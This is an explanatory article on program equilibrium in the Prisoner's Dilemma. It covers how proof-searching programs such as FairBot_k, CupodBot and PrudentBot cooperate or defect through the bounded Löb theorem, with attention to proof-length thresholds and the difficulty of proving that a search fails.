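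Stevens says only that f "grows sufficiently fast" and doesn't ask whether S can prove that it does. Stevens's objection is therefore to the theorem's conclusion, while the counterexample concerns the condition on f. If the 2026 gap is the one that Levine's wording suggests, Stevens was right to suspect nonstandard numbers but wrong about where in the theorem they cause the problem.

### How large is k̂?

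k̂ is an ordinary number, but it could be enormous, and nobody knows a usable value for it. One reason is that Duclaux and colleagues often establish that a sentence has a proof by showing that it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms and then applying the completeness theorem. This method doesn't show how long the proof is.

The simplest example is FairBotₖ against a program that always cooperates. The sentence "for every k, this program cooperates with FairBotₖ" is true in every structure, so it has a proof of some length N. FairBotₖ therefore finds a proof once k exceeds N plus the few symbols needed to substitute k. But N could be a thousand or a trillion. For two copies of FairBotₖ, the premise of the bounded Löb theorem is proved in the same way, and the length of that proof is just as uncertain.

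A mathematician could find these lengths by writing out the proofs in full and counting the symbols, though this would take a lot of work.

The result would matter because the length of the premise's proof affects the constant d, where d · lg k is the number of symbols S needs to prove the self-referential sentence ψ(k). That proof must fit within the limit g(k). The table shows roughly how large k must be for two values of d, ignoring the other constants. The first row unrealistically assumes that proofs don't expand when S verifies them. The other rows use an expansion of n¹⁶, in line with the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved.

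| Expansion E(n) | Choice of g(k) | k needed if d = 1,000 | k needed if d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | √(k · lg k) | 25 million | 45 trillion |
| n¹⁶ | (lg k)² | 10³⁰¹ | a number with about 301,000 digits |
| n¹⁶ | (lg k)³ | 10¹²⁶ | 10³⁰¹ |

In the second row, the proof fits only if lg k is at least d, so k must be at least 2^d. Choosing a larger g reduces this number considerably, so much of its size comes from the method of proof.

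Two copies of FairBotₖ might start to cooperate at a much smaller k, because there may be a shorter proof that doesn't follow Löb's argument. But k also has a lower limit, because in the system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. To cooperate, FairBotₖ has to prove a sentence that describes both programs and states that its opponent cooperates, so k must be at least the length of that sentence.

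### Levine's open problem

The problem that Sol was checking is now MAIS-01 in a public repository of open problems that Levine set up. The goal is to find the least overhead in the ordinary Löb theorem as a function of the lengths of φ and of the proof of □φ → φ.

Most of the overhead comes from verifying one proof inside S, so a polynomial upper bound seems to follow from the expansion bound of Duclaux and colleagues, at least for their system. A bound with explicit constants is still missing. Levine expects such a bound to turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

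Even a complete answer wouldn't give k̂ directly, because MAIS-01 starts from □φ → φ, whereas the code of FairBotₖ only gives □ₖ p(k) → p(k). Levine therefore poses the calculation of k̂ as a separate task. Someone would have to choose a system and a coding, prove the growth comparisons inside S, and then use the repaired argument to calculate a number.

Levine also suggests an experiment that could come first. A researcher would implement bounded proof search in a weak system, give it two specific agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs could indicate whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' programs.

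### Finding a proof takes longer than checking it

Even if k̂ were only 1,000, FairBotₖ would be unusable in practice if it searched exhaustively, because k̂ only guarantees that a short enough proof exists. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10ⁿ texts of length n. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ texts per second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have finished the texts of up to 35 symbols and would still be checking those with 36.

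Each extra symbol multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by ten, so the search would still have to check exponentially many texts even with a polynomial bound on the length of the shortest proof. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by proving what each search would return instead of running it.

A guided search can do much better than an exhaustive one. The automated pipeline in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* found proofs for 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of programs play. FairBotₖ could not use these proofs, because they are Lean proofs about the programs rather than proofs in S, but a similar tool could look for proofs in S. An agent could also accept a proof from someone else and check it, which takes far less time than finding one. As long as the agent runs the full search when it has no valid proof, it takes the same action as it would by searching exhaustively from the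 start.

These shortcuts only help when there is a proof to find. If there is none, the agent has to check every text of at most k symbols before it can act on the failure, unless its designer can show in some other way that the search will fail. Soundness is sometimes enough to show this. For example, S can't prove that DefectBot cooperates, because DefectBot doesn't, so the designer knows without running the search that it will fail.

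## Cooperation between programs that search for short proofs

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two self-interested players both defect, since each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The argument assumes that one player's choice can't affect the other's. This assumption fails when the players are programs that read each other's source code, because a change to one program can change what the other does.

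The game works as follows. Two people each submit a program. Each program receives the source code of the other and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and each person then gets a payoff. The table gives one person's payoff, with numbers from Duclaux and colleagues:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own program cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Own program defects | 3 | 0 |

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other program stays the same. Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium, as in the ordinary game, but other pairs do too.

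### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that achieves cooperation is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, dates the idea to the 1980s at the latest. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. If a player replaces one copy with any other program, the remaining copy defects and the player earns at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium.

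Comparing program texts works in other games too. Moshe Tennenholtz used this method in 2004 to show which payoffs programs can reach in equilibrium, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). Programs can reach all the payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as no player gets less than the others could hold them down to.

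CliqueBot reacts to how a program is written rather than to what it does. If two people write CliqueBot independently and one of them names a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. A designer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of every one in advance.

### FairBotₖ

Slepnev proposed a more flexible program on LessWrong in 2010. FairBotₖ runs like this:

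```
FairBotₖ(opponent):
    look for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, of
        "opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ"
    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot(k).

Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBotₖ searches for a proof of a false sentence. Because S is sound, no such proof of any length exists, so FairBotₖ defects at every k.

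CooperateBot always cooperates. When k is large enough, FairBotₖ finds a proof of this and cooperates too. For smaller k, it finds no proof, so it defects and exploits CooperateBot for a payoff of 3.

LaVictoire regards FairBotₖ's cooperation with CooperateBot as a flaw, since defecting would give FairBotₖ a better outcome and CooperateBot would never retaliate. Anything that ignores an agent's behaviour is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent shouldn't make concessions "to rocks that happened not to fall on them". LaVictoire and several co-workers designed PrudentBot, which avoids this flaw, but it relies on proofs that another program's search fails, and such proofs are hard to keep short.

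No opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, which means that FairBotₖ never cooperates while its opponent defects. It cooperates only if it finds a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with it. Everything S proves is true, so in that case the opponent does cooperate.

Against opponents that halt, the argument requires only that S is consistent. If the opponent defected, S could verify its finite run step by step. S would then prove both that the opponent defects and that it cooperates, so S would be inconsistent.

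The guarantee holds for every k, even against opponents with far more computing power. It also makes two copies of FairBotₖ an equilibrium if they cooperate with each other. A player who switches to another program could get a payoff above 2 only by defecting while FairBotₖ cooperates, which the guarantee rules out.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

It isn't obvious that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the other copy finds a proof, which would have to show that the first copy finds a proof, and so on. If so, both searches would fail, because a text of k symbols can't contain an endless series of proofs, and both programs would defect.

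Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty whether the programs would cooperate or defect. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

Whether the programs cooperate or defect is fixed, because they are deterministic and a given sentence either has a proof of at most k symbols or doesn't. The code alone doesn't make the correct answer obvious, and people also often think that both answers fit it. They reason that if a short proof of cooperation exists, the programs cooperate and the proof is right, and that if none exists, the programs defect.

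### Why they cooperate

The bounded Löb theorem settles the question. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ".

1. Reason inside S, and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. FairBotₖ checks every text of at most k symbols, so it finds this proof and cooperates. So p(k) is true.
3. This argument is the same for every k, so a single proof in S covers all of them: ⊢ ∀k: □ₖ p(k) → p(k).
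4. That is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k. So there is a threshold k̂ above which p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.
5. For each such k, both copies find a proof and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues have checked this result in Lean for their own proof system.

Step 3 requires only that the programs cooperate if there is a short proof. The theorem derives cooperation from this by using a self-referential sentence, which here amounts to "if this sentence has a short enough proof, the two programs cooperate". This sentence refers to its own proof instead of to an endless series of further proofs, so the whole argument is finite. The regress argument shows only that the proof would never end if S had to establish first that the opponent's search succeeds.

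FairBotₖ doesn't run its opponent, and its search always halts, so two such programs can't get stuck calling each other. The regress may also seem convincing because it suggests that they would.

The same argument does not prove that the copies defect. Let q(k) be "FairBotₖ defects against FairBotₖ". FairBotₖ doesn't search for proofs of q(k), so a short proof of q(k) has no effect on it. It defects only if there is no short proof of cooperation. To rule out such a proof for every k whenever q(k) has a short proof, S would have to prove that it never proves both sentences, and S can't prove its own consistency. LaVictoire traces the asymmetry to the fact that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but nothing similar holds for defection.

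The result is reversed for CUPOD, which Duclaux and colleagues call CupodBot(k) and which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large, even though it looks like the more cooperative of the two programs. If there is a short proof that both copies defect, they find it and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof therefore exists for large k.

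Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations that cooperate only because neither has a reason to expect betrayal may stop cooperating once they understand each other well. They suggest that such organisations adopt FairBotₖ's rule before opening their own rules to inspection.

The result also holds when a program can't be certain what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, that probability is at least 80%, or 81% if the copies' random choices are independent.

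### Programs that are not copies

So far both players have had the same code and the same k, and CliqueBot also cooperates in that case. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBotₖ can also cooperate with programs that differ from it. Critch proved a general result about this, using the following definition. Let G be an increasing function, and let Aₖ be a program with a parameter k.

Let ℓ be the length of an opponent's code. Aₖ is **G-fair** if S can prove that Aₖ cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with Aₖ.

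A version of FairBotₖ that searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols is G-fair. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because the definition requires cooperation in some cases but never forbids it. G-fair programs need not resemble each other and can be written in different programming languages.

**Critch's cooperation theorem.** Suppose f satisfies the conditions of the bounded Löb theorem and G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ). Then for any two G-fair programs Aₘ and Bₙ, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r.

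The search limit has to grow with the opponent's code because the two parameters can be very different. Suppose FairBotₘ could only search proofs of up to m symbols, where m is a million, and it met FairBotₙ, where n is a number with two million digits. The code of FairBotₙ contains n, and a proof about FairBotₙ has to identify that program, so the proof would usually contain those two million digits as well. No such proof fits into a million symbols, so FairBotₘ would defect. For any m there are values of n this large, so no threshold r would be enough. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* says the limit needs a term "adjusting for the size of its input".

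The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the sentence p(k), "for all m and n greater than k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other":

1. Inside S, suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any m and n greater than k.
2. Substituting m and n into this proof gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ. The substitution adds at most a constant multiple of lg m + lg n symbols.
3. Aₘ has to respond to proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of Bₙ's code. This code contains n in binary, so ℓ is at least lg n and 2^ℓ is at least n. So G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(n).
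4. For large k, m covers the multiple of lg m, and 6f(n) covers both f(k) and the multiple of lg n. The proof from step 2 is therefore short enough, and Aₘ cooperates.
5. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that Bₙ cooperates. So if p(k) has a short proof, p(k) is true, which is the premise the theorem needs.

How much longer the search has to be depends on the proof expansion function E. If E is linear, f(k) = (lg k)² is large enough, and G(ℓ) only has to exceed 6ℓ². An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code then adds about 6 million symbols to the limit. With E(n) = n¹⁶, the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved, f(k) = (lg k)¹⁷ is large enough, and the same opponent adds about 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols. The theorem requires these increases, but real pairs of programs may need much smaller ones.

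To get FairBotₖ to cooperate, an opponent also has to make its own cooperation easy to prove. Critch and colleagues consider this desirable because it gives other designers a reason to write legible programs. But if a program's code is too complicated for a short proof, FairBotₖ defects against it even if it would have cooperated.

### FairBotₖ against its mirror image

CupodBot(k) is FairBotₖ with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two meet, FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates for large k, but they couldn't prove it. The symmetry suggests that the programs take opposite actions. If so, FairBotₖ must be the one defecting, since no opponent can exploit it. But both programs use the same proof checker, and exchanging the words in their code doesn't exchange them inside the checker, so statements about cooperation might have shorter proofs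 than the matching statements about defection.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem in November 2026 by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable, because its extra axiom doesn't specify which action symbol stands for 0 and which for 1. They transpose formulas, proofs and programs by exchanging the two actions everywhere.

1. Take any proof in S and transpose every formula in it. Logical steps remain valid, because they don't depend on which symbol occurs. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither action symbol, so they stay the same. The extra axiom turns into a version with the symbols exchanged, which Duclaux and colleagues also include as an axiom. The result is a proof of the transposed sentence with exactly the same length.
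2. Transposing a program changes the actions in its code and in the sentences it tries to prove. By step 1, a program's search succeeds exactly when the transposed program's search does. So if we transpose both players, each of them takes the opposite action.
3. Transposing FairBotₖ gives CupodBot(k), and transposing CupodBot(k) gives FairBotₖ. If we transpose both players in their match, we get the same match with the seats exchanged, and every action is reversed. So the two programs must take opposite actions.
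4. FairBotₖ can't cooperate while its opponent defects. So FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

In step 2, transposing "FairBotₖ cooperates" must give "CupodBot(k) defects". But a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and a plain number contains no action symbols, so transposing would give "FairBotₖ defects" instead. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols. The expression describes what FairBotₖ and CupodBot(k) have in common and specifies which action goes where, so exchanging the symbols turns a name for one program into a name for the other.

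The result holds for every k because the argument compares proof lengths without estimating them. It also means that both programs fail to find the proofs they search for, even though the sentences to be proved are true. CupodBot(k) cooperates and FairBotₖ defects, but neither fact has a proof of at most k symbols, however large k is.

This proof settles the match only for the system of Duclaux and colleagues. In a system that fixed "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, a proof and its transposed version might differ slightly in length, and step 1 would fail. Such a detail is unlikely to change the outcome, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

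### Programs that look for conditionals

Critch and colleagues also studied programs that search for a proof linking their own action to their opponent's. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

Two exact copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate, because the sentence each one tries to prove is "if this program cooperates, this program cooperates", which is trivial. Against FairBotₖ the sentence is no longer trivial, but the bounded Löb theorem shows that both programs cooperate for large k.

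In Example 5.3(a) of the original paper, Critch and colleagues wrongly stated that DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

DIMCID(k) is IndignationBot with a limit on proof length, and the same argument applies to it, with the bounded Löb theorem replacing the ordinary one. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that DIMCID(k) defects. Adding a little text turns it into a proof of the conditional, which still fits within k symbols when k is large. DIMCID(k) then finds this proof and defects.

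*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* had stated years earlier that the version with a length limit defects against CooperateBot. The wrong answer therefore contradicted one of Critch's own results, which shows how easily intuition misleads people about these programs.

CIMCIC(k) does not share this vulnerability, even though a proof that it defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". CIMCIC(k) would respond to a short proof of this kind by cooperating, so S would have proved something false. DIMCID(k) responds to a proof that it defects by defecting, which makes the proved statement true.

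### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how a library of programs would play. In the table, C stands for "cooperates" and D for "defects", and the left-column program's action comes first. The outcomes hold for large k.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against FairBotₖ | Against CupodBot(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | Never | D, D | D, D |
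| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | C, C | C, C |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot | C, D (assumed) | C, C |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot | C, D (assumed) | C, C |
| FairBotₖ | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | C, C | D, C |
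| CupodBot(k) | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects | C, D | D, D |

The two assumed outcomes depend on whether FairBotₖ can prove within k symbols that a search fails, which nobody knows. For an extended library of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues determined in Lean the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings and proved conditional results for the other nine.

They then looked for equilibria in which each person picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. In some equilibria the programs always cooperate, in others they always defect, and in one both programs cooperate with probability 11/18. FairBotₖ is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each person chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

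The chance of meeting FairBotₖ can remove the incentive to exploit CooperateBot. For example, suppose two players each choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBotₖ with probability 1/3. A player who switched to DefectBot would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against FairBotₖ, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the two assumed outcomes were changed to mutual cooperation, 959 of the 1,000 did. These results are encouraging for FairBotₖ, but the library of programs is small and hand-picked, and the payoffs don't reflect the computation needed to search for proofs.

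### Running the opponent instead

Cooper and colleagues argue that proofs are the wrong tool for many real opponents. It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but it is easy to run the network and see what it does. Another advantage of simulation is that an agent using it treats programs that behave alike the same way, however differently they are written.

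Caspar Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. The chance of immediate cooperation is needed because two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. When two εGroundedFairBots play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates immediately. Each program further up the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate.

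DefectBot can exploit εGroundedFairBot with probability ε, but can never exploit FairBotₖ. Reducing ε makes exploitation less likely but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 99 when ε = 0.01. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the program's weaknesses.

Games with three players are harder. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the other programs on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs get smaller counts,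 so the simulations can't nest more deeply than the original count.

With this shared sequence, programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, programs based on simulation can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text comparison can. Levine reports that supporters of simulation still consider it "more robust, and less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem.

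Oesterheld also argued that simulation is more efficient, since an exhaustive search for a proof takes exponential time. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs first try the proof that they cooperate, the search takes a fraction of a second. But their designers must know that proof in advance, and a different opponent may require a different proof.

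Duclaux and colleagues describe the two methods as "two sides of the same coin", because a record of a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. But a proof can be much shorter than the run it describes. Simulating FairBotₖ means running its entire search, which is infeasible even for a k of 100 if the search is exhaustive and finds nothing early. The length of the proof that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate grows only in proportion to lg k. For a neural network, simulation is likely to be easier, since a single run takes little time and people may be unable to find a proof shorter than the record of that run.

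## Why a failed search is hard to prove

Most of the cooperation between proof-searching programs comes from searches that succeed. FairBotₖ cooperates because it finds a proof, and its opponent can prove that it finds one. But when their searches fail, FairBotₖ defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. To predict either action, an opponent has to prove that the search fails, which can take far more symbols than proving that one succeeds.

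### One text or all of them

If φ has a proof of n symbols and n is at most k, S can prove that a search with limit k succeeds just by verifying that proof. This takes at most E(n) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function, plus a few for the digits of k. If n is 500, the length is almost the same for k = 1,000 as for k = 10¹⁰⁰.

A failed search leaves no proof of φ to verify. The obvious proof of failure goes through every text of at most k symbols and shows that none proves φ. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that the number of these texts is exponential in k.

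A person can often show much more easily that a search fails by relying on the soundness of S, as in FairBotₖ's match against DefectBot. But this argument doesn't work inside S, because S can't prove its own soundness, or even its own consistency.

### AntiBot

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S can't always prove a failure within the limit of the search that failed. Against a copy of itself, AntiBot runs like this:

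```
AntiBot(k):
    look for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, of
        "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)"
    if there is one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Let φ be the sentence in quotation marks.

1. Suppose φ has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates. But S is sound, so AntiBot defects. It can't do both, so φ has no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which makes φ true.
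3. Now suppose that whenever a search with limit k fails, S can prove within k symbols what the program does next. Then φ would have a proof of at most k symbols, which step 1 rules out.

This holds for every k, so a higher limit doesn't help if AntiBot's limit rises too. S does have a longer proof of φ, since it can check every text of at most k symbols. An agent with a high enough limit can therefore prove that AntiBot(k) defects. (The diagonal rule deliberately builds the same reversal into an agent.)

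AntiBot is contrived, and the argument doesn't show how long the proof of a more ordinary failure has to be.

### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con(n) be the sentence that no proof in S with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If S had a proof of a contradiction with slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof of φ, whatever φ is, and every search with limit k would succeed. So adding a few lines to a proof that one such search fails gives a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k. The proof of failure can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than the shortest proof of Con(n).

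S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because the sentence is true and checking it is a finite task. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Friedman never published the result. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the lower bound comes from Gödel's argument with lengths attached:

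1. Let δ(n) be a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof of length at most n". It is true, for the same reason that AntiBot defects, and all its proofs have more than n symbols.
2. If δ(n) did have a proof of at most n symbols, S could verify that proof in E(n) symbols and so prove that δ(n) is false. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of about n + E(n) symbols.
3. So Con(m) implies δ(n) if m is slightly more than n + E(n). S can prove this implication in a few symbols, apart from the digits of n.
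4. A proof of Con(m) with much fewer than n symbols would therefore give a proof of δ(n) that is too short. So Con(m) needs roughly n symbols or more.

The value of ε depends on how much proofs expand. With E(n) = n¹⁶, the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved, m is about n¹⁶ and ε is about 1/16. With linear expansion, which Critch considers realistic, the lower bound is proportional to m. But even then this argument can't show that Con(m) needs m symbols, because verifying a proof takes at least as many symbols as the proof contains. So m is at least 2n, and the bound is at most about m/2.

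### How short can a proof of Con(n) be?

Pudlák proved in 1986 that the answer to Friedman's question is yes for many theories, though Gödel's theorem might suggest that it is no. The proof uses a definition of truth instead of checking candidates one at a time. S can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains no sentence longer than n symbols. S can therefore show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each rule leads from true sentences to true ones. Every line is then true, so no line is a contradiction.

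The best bounds apply to different theories. A theory is sequential if it can code any finite sequence of its objects as a single object, and finitely axiomatized if it has finitely many axioms. With Rosser's C-rule, one can name an object in a proof after proving that it exists.

| Bound on the shortest proof of Con(n) | Where it holds | Symbols for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
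| At least n^ε | Consistent theories that contain a weak arithmetic | 2, if ε = 1/16 |
| At least n/(lg n)² | Proof systems with the C-rule | 2,500 |
| At most a constant times n | Finitely axiomatized sequential theories with the C-rule | 1,000,000 |
| At most a polynomial in n | Finitely axiomatized sequential theories, Peano Arithmetic, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | 10¹², if the polynomial is n² |

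Peano Arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for each formula, so it isn't finitely axiomatized and the linear bound doesn't cover it. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives only the n^ε lower bound and the polynomial upper bound for it.

According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether their system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. A linear upper bound wouldn't settle this, because the constant could be 5, and an agent that stops searching at k symbols can't use a proof of 5k symbols. The answer may even depend on the proof format. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) ignores polynomial differences between formats, but here a factor of two could matter.

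Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. Timothy Chow asked whether Peano Arithmetic could rule out contradictions with fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, using a proof that also has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. He thought it plausible but wasn't sure. Urquhart (2018) replied in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, citing Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)², which is too small to decide the matter.

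The polynomial upper bound also applies only to searches for contradictions. Let φ be the statement that a given logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. Any such choice gives a short proof of φ, so a proof that the search for φ fails also proves that no such choice exists, which means the formula's negation is a tautology. If S had polynomial-length proofs for all failed searches, every tautology would therefore have a short proof. By a theorem of Cook and Reckhow, that would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

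### FairBotₖ against CupodTrollBot

In some matches the outcome depends on whether Con(n) has such a short proof. Duclaux and colleagues construct a program called CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot(k):

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    look for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, of
        "opponent is the program CupodBot(k)"
    if there is one, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
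```

When CupodTrollBot plays FairBotₖ, it searches for a proof of a false sentence. The search fails at every k, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBotₖ searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Since CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search fails, FairBotₖ has to prove, within k symbols, that another search with limit k fails.

If FairBotₖ finds such a proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, FairBotₖ defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, so FairBotₖ earns 3 and CupodTrollBot loses 1.

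Suppose the proof exists. S can prove from CupodTrollBot's code that it cooperates with FairBotₖ only if its search fails, so S also proves that the search fails, and hence proves Con(n) for some n just below k. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that S would prove Con(k − O(lg k)) within k + O((lg k)²) symbols, where O(x) means at most a constant multiple of x.

The converse nearly holds. S can compare the two programs and prove in a few symbols that FairBotₖ isn't CupodBot(k), so a proof that they are the same would lead to a contradiction only slightly longer than k. If S can prove in slightly fewer than k symbols that no contradiction of that length exists, FairBotₖ finds its proof and cooperates. The known upper and lower bounds on the length of such a consistency proof don't settle whether S can do this.

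CupodTrollBot could avoid the difficulty by comparing its opponent's code with CupodBot(k) directly instead of searching for a proof. For large k, it would still act as before toward every opponent. But S could then prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBotₖ by following the comparison step by step, so FairBotₖ would cooperate. FairBotₖ's action can therefore depend on how its opponent reaches a decision, even when the decision is the same.

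### Undecided outcomes in the 2026 formalization

The same problem affects programs that are simpler and look less artificial than CupodTrollBot, such as DBot. DBot cooperates with opponents that defect against DefectBot. FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot only because its search fails. To prove that DBot cooperates, FairBotₖ would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

This is why Duclaux and colleagues left nine pairings in their library of twelve programs undecided. All nine involve either FairBotₖ or CIMCIC(k), which cooperate only if they find a proof:

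- FairBotₖ against DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot and DIMDID(k), which defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's.
- CIMCIC(k) against DBot, EBot, CupodBot(k), CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which defects only against FairBotₖ.

The conditional results for these pairings give one outcome if the proof fits within k symbols and another if it doesn't. CIMCIC(k) against CupodBot(k) has three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, both cooperate. Otherwise CIMCIC(k) defects. CupodBot(k) then defects too if it can prove CIMCIC(k)'s defection within k symbols, and cooperates if it can't.

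To calculate equilibria, Duclaux and colleagues need a definite payoff for every pairing, so they assume that the proofs don't fit within the length limit. In all nine pairings, FairBotₖ or CIMCIC(k) then defects while its opponent cooperates. They present this assumption as a convention, and none of their theorems depends on it.

If the proofs are assumed to fit within the length limit, the library of eight programs has the same fully cooperative equilibria, but two new equilibria appear in which both programs cooperate with probability 14/27 and 43/147. In the simulations, the 41 populations that don't reach full cooperation are still defecting at the end of the longest runs, because FairBotₖ spreads very slowly among defectors.

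The convention matters more in a version of the game where each program receives only probabilities for who its opponent is. If the proofs don't fit, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the programs have enough information about each other, and remains one as they get more. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high levels of information, and simulated populations reach it there. But there is no longer a single threshold, because fully cooperative equilibria can also appear at low levels, disappear as the level rises and then return.

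### PrudentBot

The difficulty already appears without a limit on proof length, in the program that LaVictoire and five co-authors designed to exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

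CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PA+1 can, because it adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

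Peano Arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can verify PA+1's proof of this, because that proof is finite. It can therefore prove that FairBot meets the second condition. Löb's theorem then implies that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as it does for two FairBots. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both conditions, it would not cooperate with itself.

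Critch and colleagues asked for a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power. Duclaux and colleagues give one that searches for both proofs in S with the same limit k. If proofs that a search fails don't fit within the limit, this version defects against all 14 programs they tested, including FairBotₖ and itself. If they do fit, it cooperates with FairBotₖ, EBot, CIMCIC(k) and itself.

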